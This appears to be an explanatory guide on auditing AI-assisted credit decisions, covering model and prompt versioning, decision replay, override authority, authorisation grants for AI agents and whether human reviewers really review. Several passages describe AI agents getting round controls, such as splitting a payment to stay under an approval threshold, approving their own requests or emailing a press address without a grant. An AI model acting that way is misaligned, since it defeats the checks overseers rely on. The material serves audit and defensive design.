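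Even with a fixed identifier, a model's answers can change because the supplier can change the servers behind it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded its models' answers in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

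A customer who logged only the model's name would have seen no change in its logs during these faults. If the lender's model misread several payslips on such a day, the lender could not tell from its own records that a server fault was the cause. If the lender keeps the supplier's identifier for each request, the supplier can at least search for those requests.

### The change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's explanation that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the change broke its internal policies and bypassed its review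 process for prompts. The company did not name the person or explain how the change got past review.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February. An auditor who looked only at approved prompts would have missed the May change, because it never went through approval.

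xAI gave the time of the change in "PST", Pacific Standard Time, although California was on daylight time in May. Taken literally, the change happened an hour later than it would have if the company meant local time. That hardly matters in a public statement, but an hour's ambiguity would make the lender's log useless for its dispute about seven minutes. The simplest remedy is to record every time in UTC, the international reference time.

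In response, xAI promised extra checks and 24-hour monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The published history proved unreliable within two months. In July, Grok produced answers with Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes a statement in which the Grok team blamed a 7 July update to code upstream of the bot. In a blog post that month, *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that xAI's account quoted a line from the prompt that was missing from the published history. Willison called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

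A history that people update by hand has the same weakness as the lender's policy calendar, because it includes only what somebody remembered to enter. Hashing the prompt file may not help either, because other code can add instructions before the text reaches the model. The lender should hash the complete text that the model receives for each decision.

### Running the decision again

If the lender has kept both versions of the rule and the applicant's score, an auditor can usefully repeat the threshold check with each version. The auditor can test whether the software followed the rules it had by using the version recorded with the decision, and whether it had the right rules by using the version that should have applied.

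| Decision | Recorded result | Result with the stamped version | Result with version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:07, server A | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| 14:09, server C | Approve | Approve | Decline |

Only the run with version 13 reveals the fault on server C.

Replaying a decision exactly may require more than the score. Some rules look things up as they run, for example by sending a web request to a credit bureau, and the answer could be different by the time of the replay. Open Policy Agent (OPA) can save these answers in the log entry for a later replay, but the project warns that OPA drops them if the entry would otherwise be too large to upload.

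Privacy measures can also make a decision harder to replay. The lender can have OPA erase personal data from log entries before uploading them, but if that includes the credit score, nobody can replay the decision from the log alone. Beshane's prototype stores a hash of each request instead of its contents, so the lender would have to keep the applicant's data elsewhere. Hashing also does little to hide a value with few possibilities. Anyone could hash every three-digit credit score and look for the match, unless the lender mixed in a secret value first.

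Auditors should check what a supplier means by "replay". When Beshane's prototype receives the same request twice, it returns the stored decision without evaluating the policy again. This is a good way to avoid duplicate records, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the original decision.

The output of the model that reads payslips is harder to reproduce. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and normally picks among the options at random. Its operator can make it always take the most probable option by setting the "temperature" to zero, but the output may still vary. The way a chip groups its calculations can depend on how many other requests it is handling, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change which option ranks first when two are almost equally probable.

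Software faults add to this. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable option even at temperature zero. One of the 2025 bugs appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic thought this bug might also have affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there despite extensive investigation, so an outside auditor would have little chance of recreating such a fault. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited its engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

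An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can keep the same software, type of chip and number of requests processed together, and so get much closer to repeating an output exactly. Customers of a hosted model usually control few of these factors.

Repeated runs can still be informative when the auditor can't get an exact match. Suppose the auditor runs the same payslip through the same model version 60 times and gets the same income figure each time. As with the 60 clean overrides, the auditor can then estimate that no more than about 5% of runs would give a different figure. This estimate applies to the system in September, and the supplier may have been running it differently on 4 March.

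The model will often no longer exist. Google released gemini-1.5-pro-001 on 24 May 2024 and retired it exactly a year later. Google Cloud permanently deactivates retired models, and requests for them typically return an error. Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* also lists retired models as no longer available. Under the 25-month retention rule, a US lender could hold an applicant's file for more than a year after the model that read the payslips was retired. The lender should therefore save the income figure the model extracted. The auditor can compare that figure with the payslip by eye, then re-run the score calculation and the threshold rule.

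A matching replay shows that the recorded input and the recorded rules lead to the recorded result. For most applicants, it is poor evidence of which version ran, because the two versions give different results only for scores from 600 to 619. Someone who scored 500 fails under both, and someone who scored 700 passes under both. A replay also repeats any error in the input, such as a misread payslip.

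Beshane notes that a signature on the record proves only that a trusted key signed the statement. To prove that a particular policy or model ran, the lender would need trusted measurements of the running program or a cryptographic proof of the computation. But a mismatch on a fixed rule always needs an explanation, such as a wrong version stamp, missing data, a later edit or a software fault.

### A complete answer

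A lender with good records could tell the auditor:

> Server A declined the application at 14:07 on 4 March 2026 under credit policy version 13. The applicant scored 610, and the minimum was 620. The log entry contains the revision and hash of the rules, and both match our archived copy. The credit committee approved version 13 on 2 March, and server A activated it at 14:00 on 4 March. The log entry also records the model and prompt that read the applicant's payslips and the income figure the model extracted. Rerunning the archived rules on the logged score gives a decline. Server C kept using version 12 until 14:20. We recorded this on 5 March and have reviewed its decisions from those 20 minutes.

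If the log had no server labels or version stamps, the auditor might report this finding:

The lender could not show which version of its credit policy the software used for the decision at 14:07 on 4 March. Version 13 was due to take effect at 14:00, but one of the three servers kept using version 12 until 14:20, and the log entry records neither the server nor the version. The lender should record the server's identity and the version and hash of the rules in every decision entry.

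## Who approved the override, and with what authority?

Since server A was correctly running version 13, the loan officer who approved the declined applicant at 15:30 departed from the lender's policy. That is acceptable if the lender had given the officer the authority to do so. Besides the name in the log, the auditor therefore needs to know how far the officer's authority extended on the afternoon of 4 March and whether this loan fell within it.

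### Five kinds of override

People use the word "override" for acts with very different consequences. Letting one applicant through affects one loan, while an instruction to ignore the new minimum for a week could affect hundreds. The lender should have a suitable approver for each kind:

| Kind | Example at the lender | Who should approve it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing one output | An officer approves an applicant the system declined | An officer whose limit covers both the amount and the shortfall in score | With that decision |
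| Permitting one blocked action | An AI agent emails one applicant's file to an outside valuer after the policy blocked the email | The person responsible for the data, unless that person made the request | After one use, or within hours if unused |
| Standing exception | Customers with five years of clean repayments need only 605 | The credit committee, or someone it has authorised to make such exceptions | On a fixed date, or at a maximum number of loans |
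| Emergency bypass | Officers type in incomes by hand because the model that reads payslips has failed | A duty manager chosen in advance, plus a second person if time allows | Within hours, followed by a review |
| Change to the policy | The minimum score goes back to 600 | The credit committee, as for version 13 | When another version replaces it |

A series of small overrides can amount to a larger one. If an officer approved every applicant who scored between 600 and 619 for the rest of the week, each approval might be within the officer's limit, but together they would bring back version 12 without the committee's agreement. The auditor can look for this by grouping overrides by officer, score and reason. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), warns bank examiners about the same effect and treats a high volume of overrides as equivalent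 to having no minimum score.

An emergency bypass needs an end time, or it can turn into a standing exception that nobody approved. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* similarly accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validating it. It suggests telling the people concerned about the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The lender could likewise allow hand-typed incomes only for small loans and recheck each one the next day.

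### What an approval record needs

For any of these overrides, the record should contain the same basic information, and each missing item causes a different problem:

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Named person | A shared login such as "credit-team" leaves the auditor nobody to question |
| Role and limit at that time | The staff directory in September shows the officer's current role, which may be the result of a promotion in June |
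| Exact action | An approval of "Wednesday's batch" might appear to cover loans that someone added later |
| Reason | The auditor cannot tell whether the officer knew something new about the applicant |
| Evidence seen | Nobody can check whether the officer had the document that supposedly justified the approval |
| Time | The approval may have come after the lender paid out the loan |
| Expiry | Someone could use an old approval for a new action |

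The FDIC says an override brings information into the credit decision that the scoring system does not consider. This suggests checking whether the officer's reason contains such information. A letter from the applicant's employer confirming a permanent contract may qualify. "Would have passed this morning" is an objection to version 13, and the officer should take it to the credit committee. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, a blog series by a company that sells credit scores, advises lenders to drop vague reason codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous".

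Brömme lists what an auditor should be able to verify separately about an approval: the approver's identity, role, scope of authority and any delegation, the period for which the authority was valid, and the policy version. For example, if the approval screen writes "senior officer, limit €10,000" into the record, the auditor should check that separately against a register of limits that the lending team cannot edit.

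Brömme's sample approval record has no fields for the approver's role, limit or reason, or for an expiry. The model lets organisations add fields for particular types of record, and the lender would need to add these. Even a full record would not show whether the approver paid attention.

### Limits, second approvers and delegation

Banks worked out most of the rules for approvals long before they used AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes several arrangements in its examiner handbook, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026). A single officer with authority can decide quickly and is clearly accountable, but the bank takes on undue risk if that officer lacks the necessary knowledge or ethics. A committee shares knowledge, but it is slower and makes individual responsibility less clear. Many banks could reasonably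 combine the two, requiring a more senior approver for larger loans and exceptions to policy. The OCC does not recommend one arrangement over another, but it expects examiners to check that whoever approved a loan had sufficient authority under the bank's own limits.

Suppose our lender sets override limits by seniority. A senior loan officer can approve up to €10,000 for an applicant who scores up to 15 points below the minimum. The credit manager can approve applicants up to 30 points below, and anything beyond that goes to the credit committee.

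Separation of duties means that no one person controls every step of a transaction. In the OCC's example, officers who approve loans cannot also pay out the money or make the accounting entries. The people who can do so typically don't report to lending managers. Very small banks may not have enough staff for this, so examiners look for other controls, such as checks that would catch an improper payment afterwards. With an AI agent, the lender should also make sure that the agent can't record approvals of its own requests, and that the engineers who run it don't administer the system that stores the approvals.

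Two-person approval adds little protection if one person has both passwords. Both approvers also need to approve the same request. If the loan amount rises from €8,000 to €9,500 after the first approval, the two people have approved different loans, even though the record has two names on it. Including a hash of the full request in each approval would reveal the difference.

An officer's authority usually comes through delegation. The committee authorises the credit manager, who authorises the officer, and neither can pass on more authority than they hold. An auditor needs the start and end dates of both delegations. The lender should decide in advance whether the officer's authority continues if the credit manager leaves. Otherwise, the auditor might find an approval limit that looks valid but depends on one that has expired.

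A manager who signs on 5 March for an override made on 4 March can accept the result on the lender's behalf, but can't retroactively give the officer authority to make it. The manager's approval should have its own date and a label such as "ratified". Review after an emergency bypass is different, because the lender agreed beforehand that the duty manager could act first and explain later.

The OCC describes lending software that sorts applications into automatic approvals, automatic declines, recommended approvals and recommended declines. The recommendations generally go to a member of staff. The OCC expects the appropriate level of management to approve the criteria. Because nobody looks at an automatically approved loan individually, its record should identify the rule and the people who approved that rule. Putting an officer's name on the loan would be misleading.

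An agent could also avoid a threshold for automatic approval by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. If it may spend €500 without asking, it could make ten payments of €450. *AADP* (Saha, 2026) proposes budgets that apply across requests and across tools with different names. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

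### Why a click is weaker than a grant

Suppose the lender's agent displays "Send the file to the valuer?" in its chat window, and an officer clicks "Yes". The agent's own software then records a confirmation. A fault could produce the same entry without a click. Even if the officer did click, they may have seen only the words "the valuer" and not the address the agent was about to use.

A grant comes from a separate authorisation server, which a different team should run:

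1. The agent asks the server for permission to send a particular file to a particular address.
2. The server asks the officer to sign in and shows them the request.
3. The officer approves it, and the server records who approved what, and when.
4. The server gives the agent a signed token containing the permission.
5. The mail gateway compares the token with the email before delivering it.

The agent cannot forge the token without the server's signing key, and if it changes the address, the email no longer matches the token. This protection depends on how specific the permission is. A token that permits sending email in general would do little to show that the officer approved this email. Someone who stole the officer's login could also obtain a genuine grant in the officer's name.

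Zhao gives a short proof that a click cannot support a claim that a person approved an action. The proof compares a history in which a person approved the action with one in which nobody did, where both leave identical records outside the agent's control. An auditor who relies on those records must reach the same verdict in both cases, so "supported" would be wrong when nobody approved the action. The agent's confirmation doesn't help, because the agent's software could have written it in either history. The proof assumes that the authorisation server keeps accurate records and that the people being audited can't alter them. An auditor would have to test that assumption, especially where the same administrators run both the agent and the server.

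### An email to the press

Zhao applies this to a hypothetical firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. To make the claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the firm's policy P-7, version 3, a signed-in person must approve a grant before each such email goes out, and the grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

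In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain. The configuration shows what the agent could do but contains no record of any emails, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true.

**In State B, the records agree.** The server recorded that a user approved a grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later, to the same recipient and with the same attachment hash. This email met P-7, but the claim about March still needs a match for each of the other emails.

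**State C is a click without a grant.** On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's account, and the gateway confirms the delivery, but the server's log has no grant covering the email. P-7 required a grant even if the user did click and meant to send the email. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, the email violated P-7 and the claim is contradicted.

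In **State D**, the agent's log records no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Auditors therefore can't determine whether the email was compliant.

In State E, the agent's signed log contains three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The server has no grant for the fourth. People could also use the account, so the auditor can't be sure that the agent sent the fourth email, and the verdict for it is undecidable.

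The email to the press therefore settles the claim about the whole month. The firm could have stopped the email by having the gateway check for a grant before delivering it, as Zhao recommends.

P-7 allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant, rather than approving each email separately. Zhao argues that constant requests can encourage people to approve without thinking. An auditor can still check a batch if the grant lists everything in it.

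### The IETF's identity draft

Zhao's distinction between a click and a grant comes from "AI Identity Management System" (AIMS), an Internet-Draft from September 2026. AIMS replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which an IETF working group had adopted. A July version, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), already required users to delegate authority to agents acting for them and required the audit trail to include the user's details.

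The provisions of AIMS that Zhao cites match the email case as follows:

| AIMS section | Provision | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4.1 and 10.4.2 | Separate treatment of grants that a user approves and grants that an agent obtains for itself | P-7 accepts only those that a user approves |
| 10.7 | Local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and need a link to a grant | The click before the email to the press is not enough |
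| 11 | Tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields | The minimum fields include the requested action but not the recipient, so they could not show that an email matched its grant |
| 12 | A versioned policy that people can review, with its contents left to each organisation | The firm has to write P-7 itself |
| 13 | Assessment based on recorded evidence, with criteria left to each organisation | The firm and its auditor have to agree on how to reach a verdict |

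AIMS is still a draft and creates no legal duty. A firm could follow it closely and still have no rule requiring a person to approve external emails.

### Drafts for decision receipts

Several other Internet-Drafts propose receipts, which are signed records that an auditor can check without trusting the system that supplied them. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes receipts that include the identity of the decision maker, the tool or resource, the result of the policy check and the time. These receipts suit automatic approvals well, but the draft covers decisions between machines, so a receipt might identify the software that allowed an action without naming any person who approved an exception.

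*EP Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) comes closer to what the lender needs. In the June 2026 version, a named human signs an approval for a particular action, such as one transfer of a set amount to one recipient. The policy can require several approvers and limit the amount, and each approval expires. Under that version, people cannot approve their own requests, and nobody can use an approval twice. By August, Schrock also emphasised that a receipt is only evidence. An authorisation server may take the signed approval into account, but still has to decide whether to issue a grant.

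A log of completed actions leaves out refusals. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes recording the decision itself, so that refusals and expired approvals are visible too. If the lender's credit manager had refused the application at 15:10 and the officer had approved it 20 minutes later, the auditor would want to know.

All the receipt drafts are proposals by individuals, and any of them may be abandoned. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), which proposed a protocol for humans to confirm agents' decisions, has already expired. The lender can copy useful fields from the drafts now, but it should be wary of a supplier that presents any of them as an IETF standard.

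### How banks track overrides in both directions

The lender should also review overrides as a group, because a pattern may not be visible in any one file. The OCC's *Retail Lending* distinguishes low-side from high-side overrides. In a low-side override, a lender approves someone below the minimum score, as our officer did. In a high-side override, the lender declines someone above it, typically because the person doesn't meet another requirement, such as sufficient income.

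Suppose the system declined 400 applicants for low scores in March, and officers approved 60 of them. The low-side override rate would be 15%. If one officer approved 35 of the 60, the auditor should read that officer's reasons first, though the officer may just handle most of the difficult cases. A temporary rise just after version 13 took effect would not be surprising, since the FDIC accepts that override rates can go up until staff have confidence in a new system.

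A very low rate can also be a warning. The OCC notes that a complete absence of exceptions may mean the policy is too broad. It also advises banks to compare how loans with and without exceptions perform over time. Officers presumably approve the low scorers who look most promising, so if those 60 people repay well, it doesn't follow that all 400 would have.

High-side overrides are harder to judge because an applicant who never received a loan has no repayments to examine. FICO suggests that a lender with many such overrides approve a small portion of these applicants to see how their loans perform, and check whether the declines fall more heavily on particular groups. According to the OCC, community banks with simple operations generally track only low-side overrides. That makes sense for controlling losses, but it could easily miss officers who unfairly turn people away.

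US guidance on overrides has become less detailed. A Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, was the main document on bank models from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. The new guidance mentions adjustments to model outputs and the tracking of exceptions, but never uses the word "override". It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

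The guidance would also cover only part of our lender's system, even if the lender were a large US bank. It would cover the statistical model that calculates the credit score, but not the comparison of that score with 620, because it excludes simple rule-based software. It also excludes generative AI, so it would not cover the language model that reads payslips. The guidance leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems.

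On the same day, the OCC used *Model Risk Management* (2026) to withdraw its guidance on credit scoring (OCC, 1997), which had listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had seen. It also announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. For now, the most detailed US material on overrides is in the examiners' handbooks.

Some other countries have more direct rules. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires banks to document and justify overrides of model inputs and outputs, and to have someone at the appropriate level approve them. The risk management function must review overrides used by business teams before those overrides take effect. CBB, Bahrain's central bank, requires banks to identify who approves overrides of model-based credit ratings and to track the performance of the overridden cases separately.

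### The officer's approval at 15:30

With good records, the lender could answer the auditor like this:

> Ruth Hallam, a senior loan officer, approved the €8,000 loan at 15:30 on 4 March 2026, reversing the system's 14:07 decline. The applicant scored 610, which was 10 points below the minimum. Hallam could approve up to €10,000 for applicants up to 15 points below the minimum. The credit manager gave Hallam this authority on 1 September 2025, and it was valid until 31 August 2026. Hallam's reason was a letter from the applicant's employer confirming a permanent contract, which is not an input to the score. We have kept the letter, and its hash is in the approval record. Our authorisation server recorded Hallam's sign-in and a grant for this application only, which would have expired at 18:00. The payments team, which does not report to the lending department, paid out the loan on 5 March.

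Suppose that Hallam's authority had ended on 28 February and the credit manager didn't renew it until 9 March. Hallam would have had no authority to approve the loan on 4 March, however good the reason, and the later renewal wouldn't change that. Even if someone entered the renewal as valid from 1 March, the lender's two-time record would show that they made the entry on 9 March. A manager whose limit covered the loan could ratify the override, and should date the ratification the day they make it. The auditor should leave it to lawyers to decide whether the loan contract binds the lender.

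The auditor should then find out why the server issued a grant to someone whose limit had lapsed. If it never checks expiry dates, other officers may have made unauthorised overrides too. The OCC doesn't regard an isolated exception that a bank failed to notice as necessarily a cause for concern, but expects examiners to look for the root cause when there are many. The auditor might report this finding:

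A loan officer overrode a declined application on 4 March 2026 without valid authority. The officer's limit expired on 28 February, and the credit manager did not renew it until 9 March. The officer recorded a relevant reason, and the loan would have been within the expired limit. The authorisation server issued a grant without checking the expiry date. The lender should add that check, review every override this officer made between the expiry and the renewal, and search for overrides by other officers whose limits had expired.

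## Did the approver really review the case?

The record of Ruth Hallam's approval of the declined applicant could be complete even if Hallam never read the employer's letter. Attaching the letter without opening it would have left the same name, limit, reason and hash. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, points out that many organisations can show that someone overrode an AI system, but far fewer can show what that person saw or whether they could still change the outcome.

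Officers who agreed with the system are a bigger worry than those who overrode it. Suppose the lender claims that an officer considered each of the 400 declines in March. Officers had to write a reason and get permission for each of the 60 they reversed, but needed only one click to agree with each of the other 340.

People who check a computer's recommendations are prone to automation bias, relying too readily on the output and discounting contradictory information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this can lead them to miss a problem the system didn't flag or follow wrong advice. A loan officer might miss a misread payslip because no warning appeared, or wrongly confirm a decline because the screen recommended it.

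### Experiments on people who check AI advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Doctors already trained in using AI each worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult, change or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the suggestions on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for the doctors with error-free suggestions. Their accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 18.3 percentage points lower.

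The comparison group received good AI advice, so the trial measures the harm from errors in the advice, not from using AI at all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Correct AI advice made a right decision far more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy to below the baseline.

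An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
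|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so these percentages don't apply directly to a working system.

The effort needed to disagree also affects how well people review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI output when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The lender's screens could easily have the same effect, because agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a form. Asking for a short reason either way would at least make the effort more equal.

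Some studies are more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who had little reason to take care over questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field. Where experts did show bias on realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker.

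Loan officers are experts doing their own job, which is good for the lender if they have time to do it. An officer with a target of 200 files a day has much the same incentive to hurry as an online worker.

People can also underuse good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a reviewer who disagrees with the system more often is a better one.

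Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47% contained invented statements and 3.45% left something out. A reviewer would read about 68 summaries for each one with an invented statement. The paper also mentions a lawsuit in which neither the filing lawyer nor the trial court caught citations to nonexistent cases, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later threw out.

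### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments it accepted for that diagnosis. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50.

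Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It repeatedly declined to give further details.

PXDX was a matching list more than a decade old and much simpler than the AI systems of 2026, but the audit problem is the same. Each denial had a doctor's electronic signature, so an auditor who checked only for signatures would have passed all of them.

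### Uber's risk team

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software detected the suspected fraud and two members of its risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to consider other facts.

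The court nevertheless found that three of the four decisions were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced them, and the court saw no evidence that these drivers had a chance to respond. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which the court accepted as a plausible sign of real human involvement. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes that the ruling overturned the lower court on this point and quotes the finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

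Better statistics might have helped Uber. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases where the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises another part of the ruling, in which the court held that the GDPR gives people a right to information about an algorithm's logic only when the decision is solely automated. A company can therefore avoid giving this information by adding a human reviewer, so it has a reason to exaggerate what the reviewer does.

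In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in a separate case. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, says the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to a news extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

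### What the UK regulator expects

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has the most detailed current guidance on when human involvement is real. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), in which ADM means automated decision-making, sets out five criteria. The lender could support each with different evidence:

| The reviewer should | Evidence at the lender |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome | The times of the review and of the message to the applicant |
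| Be able to influence the outcome | Past cases in which officers changed it |
| Have the discretion and authority to change it | The register of officers' limits |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks | Training records and test results |
| Take the relevant data into account | A log of the documents the officer opened, and a reason specific to the case |

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and organisations to record how the human took part. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a significant effect, so a UK lender could not describe its declines as human decisions just because an officer sampled a few.

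The guidance is a draft from March 2026. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. An auditor can use the criteria now but shouldn't present them as settled rules.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers using automated recruitment tools believed their managers made the decisions, but that the tools were often making them. In its case study, a manager reads the applications that the tool marks green, looks at some of the amber ones, and barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. An auditor who averaged the manager's review time across all candidates could miss this, so the lender should measure its officers' review time for declines and approvals separately.

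Many organisations don't ask for individual approval. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 professionals in audit, security and related fields, and 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. Another 26% said humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 20% did not know how humans oversee AI decisions at their organisation. The poll didn't measure how carefully people reviewed the AI's actions, so real review is probably less common than the 36% figure suggests.

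### Tests of a reviewer

An auditor can test whether officers pay attention in several ways, each of which can mislead:

| Test | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | An officer confirms a decline four seconds after opening a ten-page file | A file can stay open while the officer is at lunch |
| Copied reasons | "Income checked" appears on 180 of 200 files | Similar cases can deserve the same reason, and a language model can easily vary the wording |
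| Override rate by reviewer | One officer reverses 1% of declines, and colleagues reverse 15% | That officer may handle the clearest cases |
| Outcomes after an override | Many of the loans an officer approved go unpaid | Results take months, and loans can go unpaid for reasons that no officer could foresee |
| Planted errors | An officer misses most of the mistakes that the lender put in deliberately | Officers may recognise the test files, and a small test is imprecise |

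Review time is most useful for showing that an officer didn't read a file. Nobody can read ten pages in four seconds, but a twenty-minute review doesn't prove that the officer read them. A log of which documents the officer opened is somewhat better evidence.

Auditors can also easily misread appeals. According to a ProPublica report on a congressional inquiry, patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were reversed. These were not PXDX denials. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80% figure can't be applied to all refusals. A low number of appeals doesn't show that denials were right either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial.

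### Six planted errors out of twenty

Planted errors come closest to measuring attention directly, because the lender knows the right answer. It could create 20 fictional applications with a mistake in each, such as a payslip from the wrong person or an income figure with an extra zero, and mix them with 100 sound ones. Without the sound files, an officer could get a perfect score by flagging everything. The lender also has to list the test files in a register that officers can't see and block any payment on them.

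If an officer catches 6 of the 20, the observed detection rate is 30%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 54%. An officer with a true rate of 12% would catch six or more about one time in 40, and one with a true rate of 54% would catch six or fewer about as rarely. A colleague who caught 10 of the 20 might be no better, so the lender shouldn't rank officers on one such test. If the officer caught 60 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%.

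Catching 30% of planted errors would not be unusual. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for wrong statements and omissions. The paper's own tests found that AI models reviewing clinical notes have particular trouble noticing omissions, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tried solved this. A lender that wants a second model to check its officers' work should therefore test that model by removing documents from some files as well as planting wrong figures.

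The planted errors also need to be about as hard to spot as real ones. Officers who catch every extra zero may still miss overtime that the model counted as regular income. If they know a test is running this week, they will probably read more carefully than usual.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose two officers each review 1,000 recommendations and reverse 10 of them, all correctly. Both have an override rate of 1%:

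| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 10 | 10 |
| Errors left | 0 | 90 |

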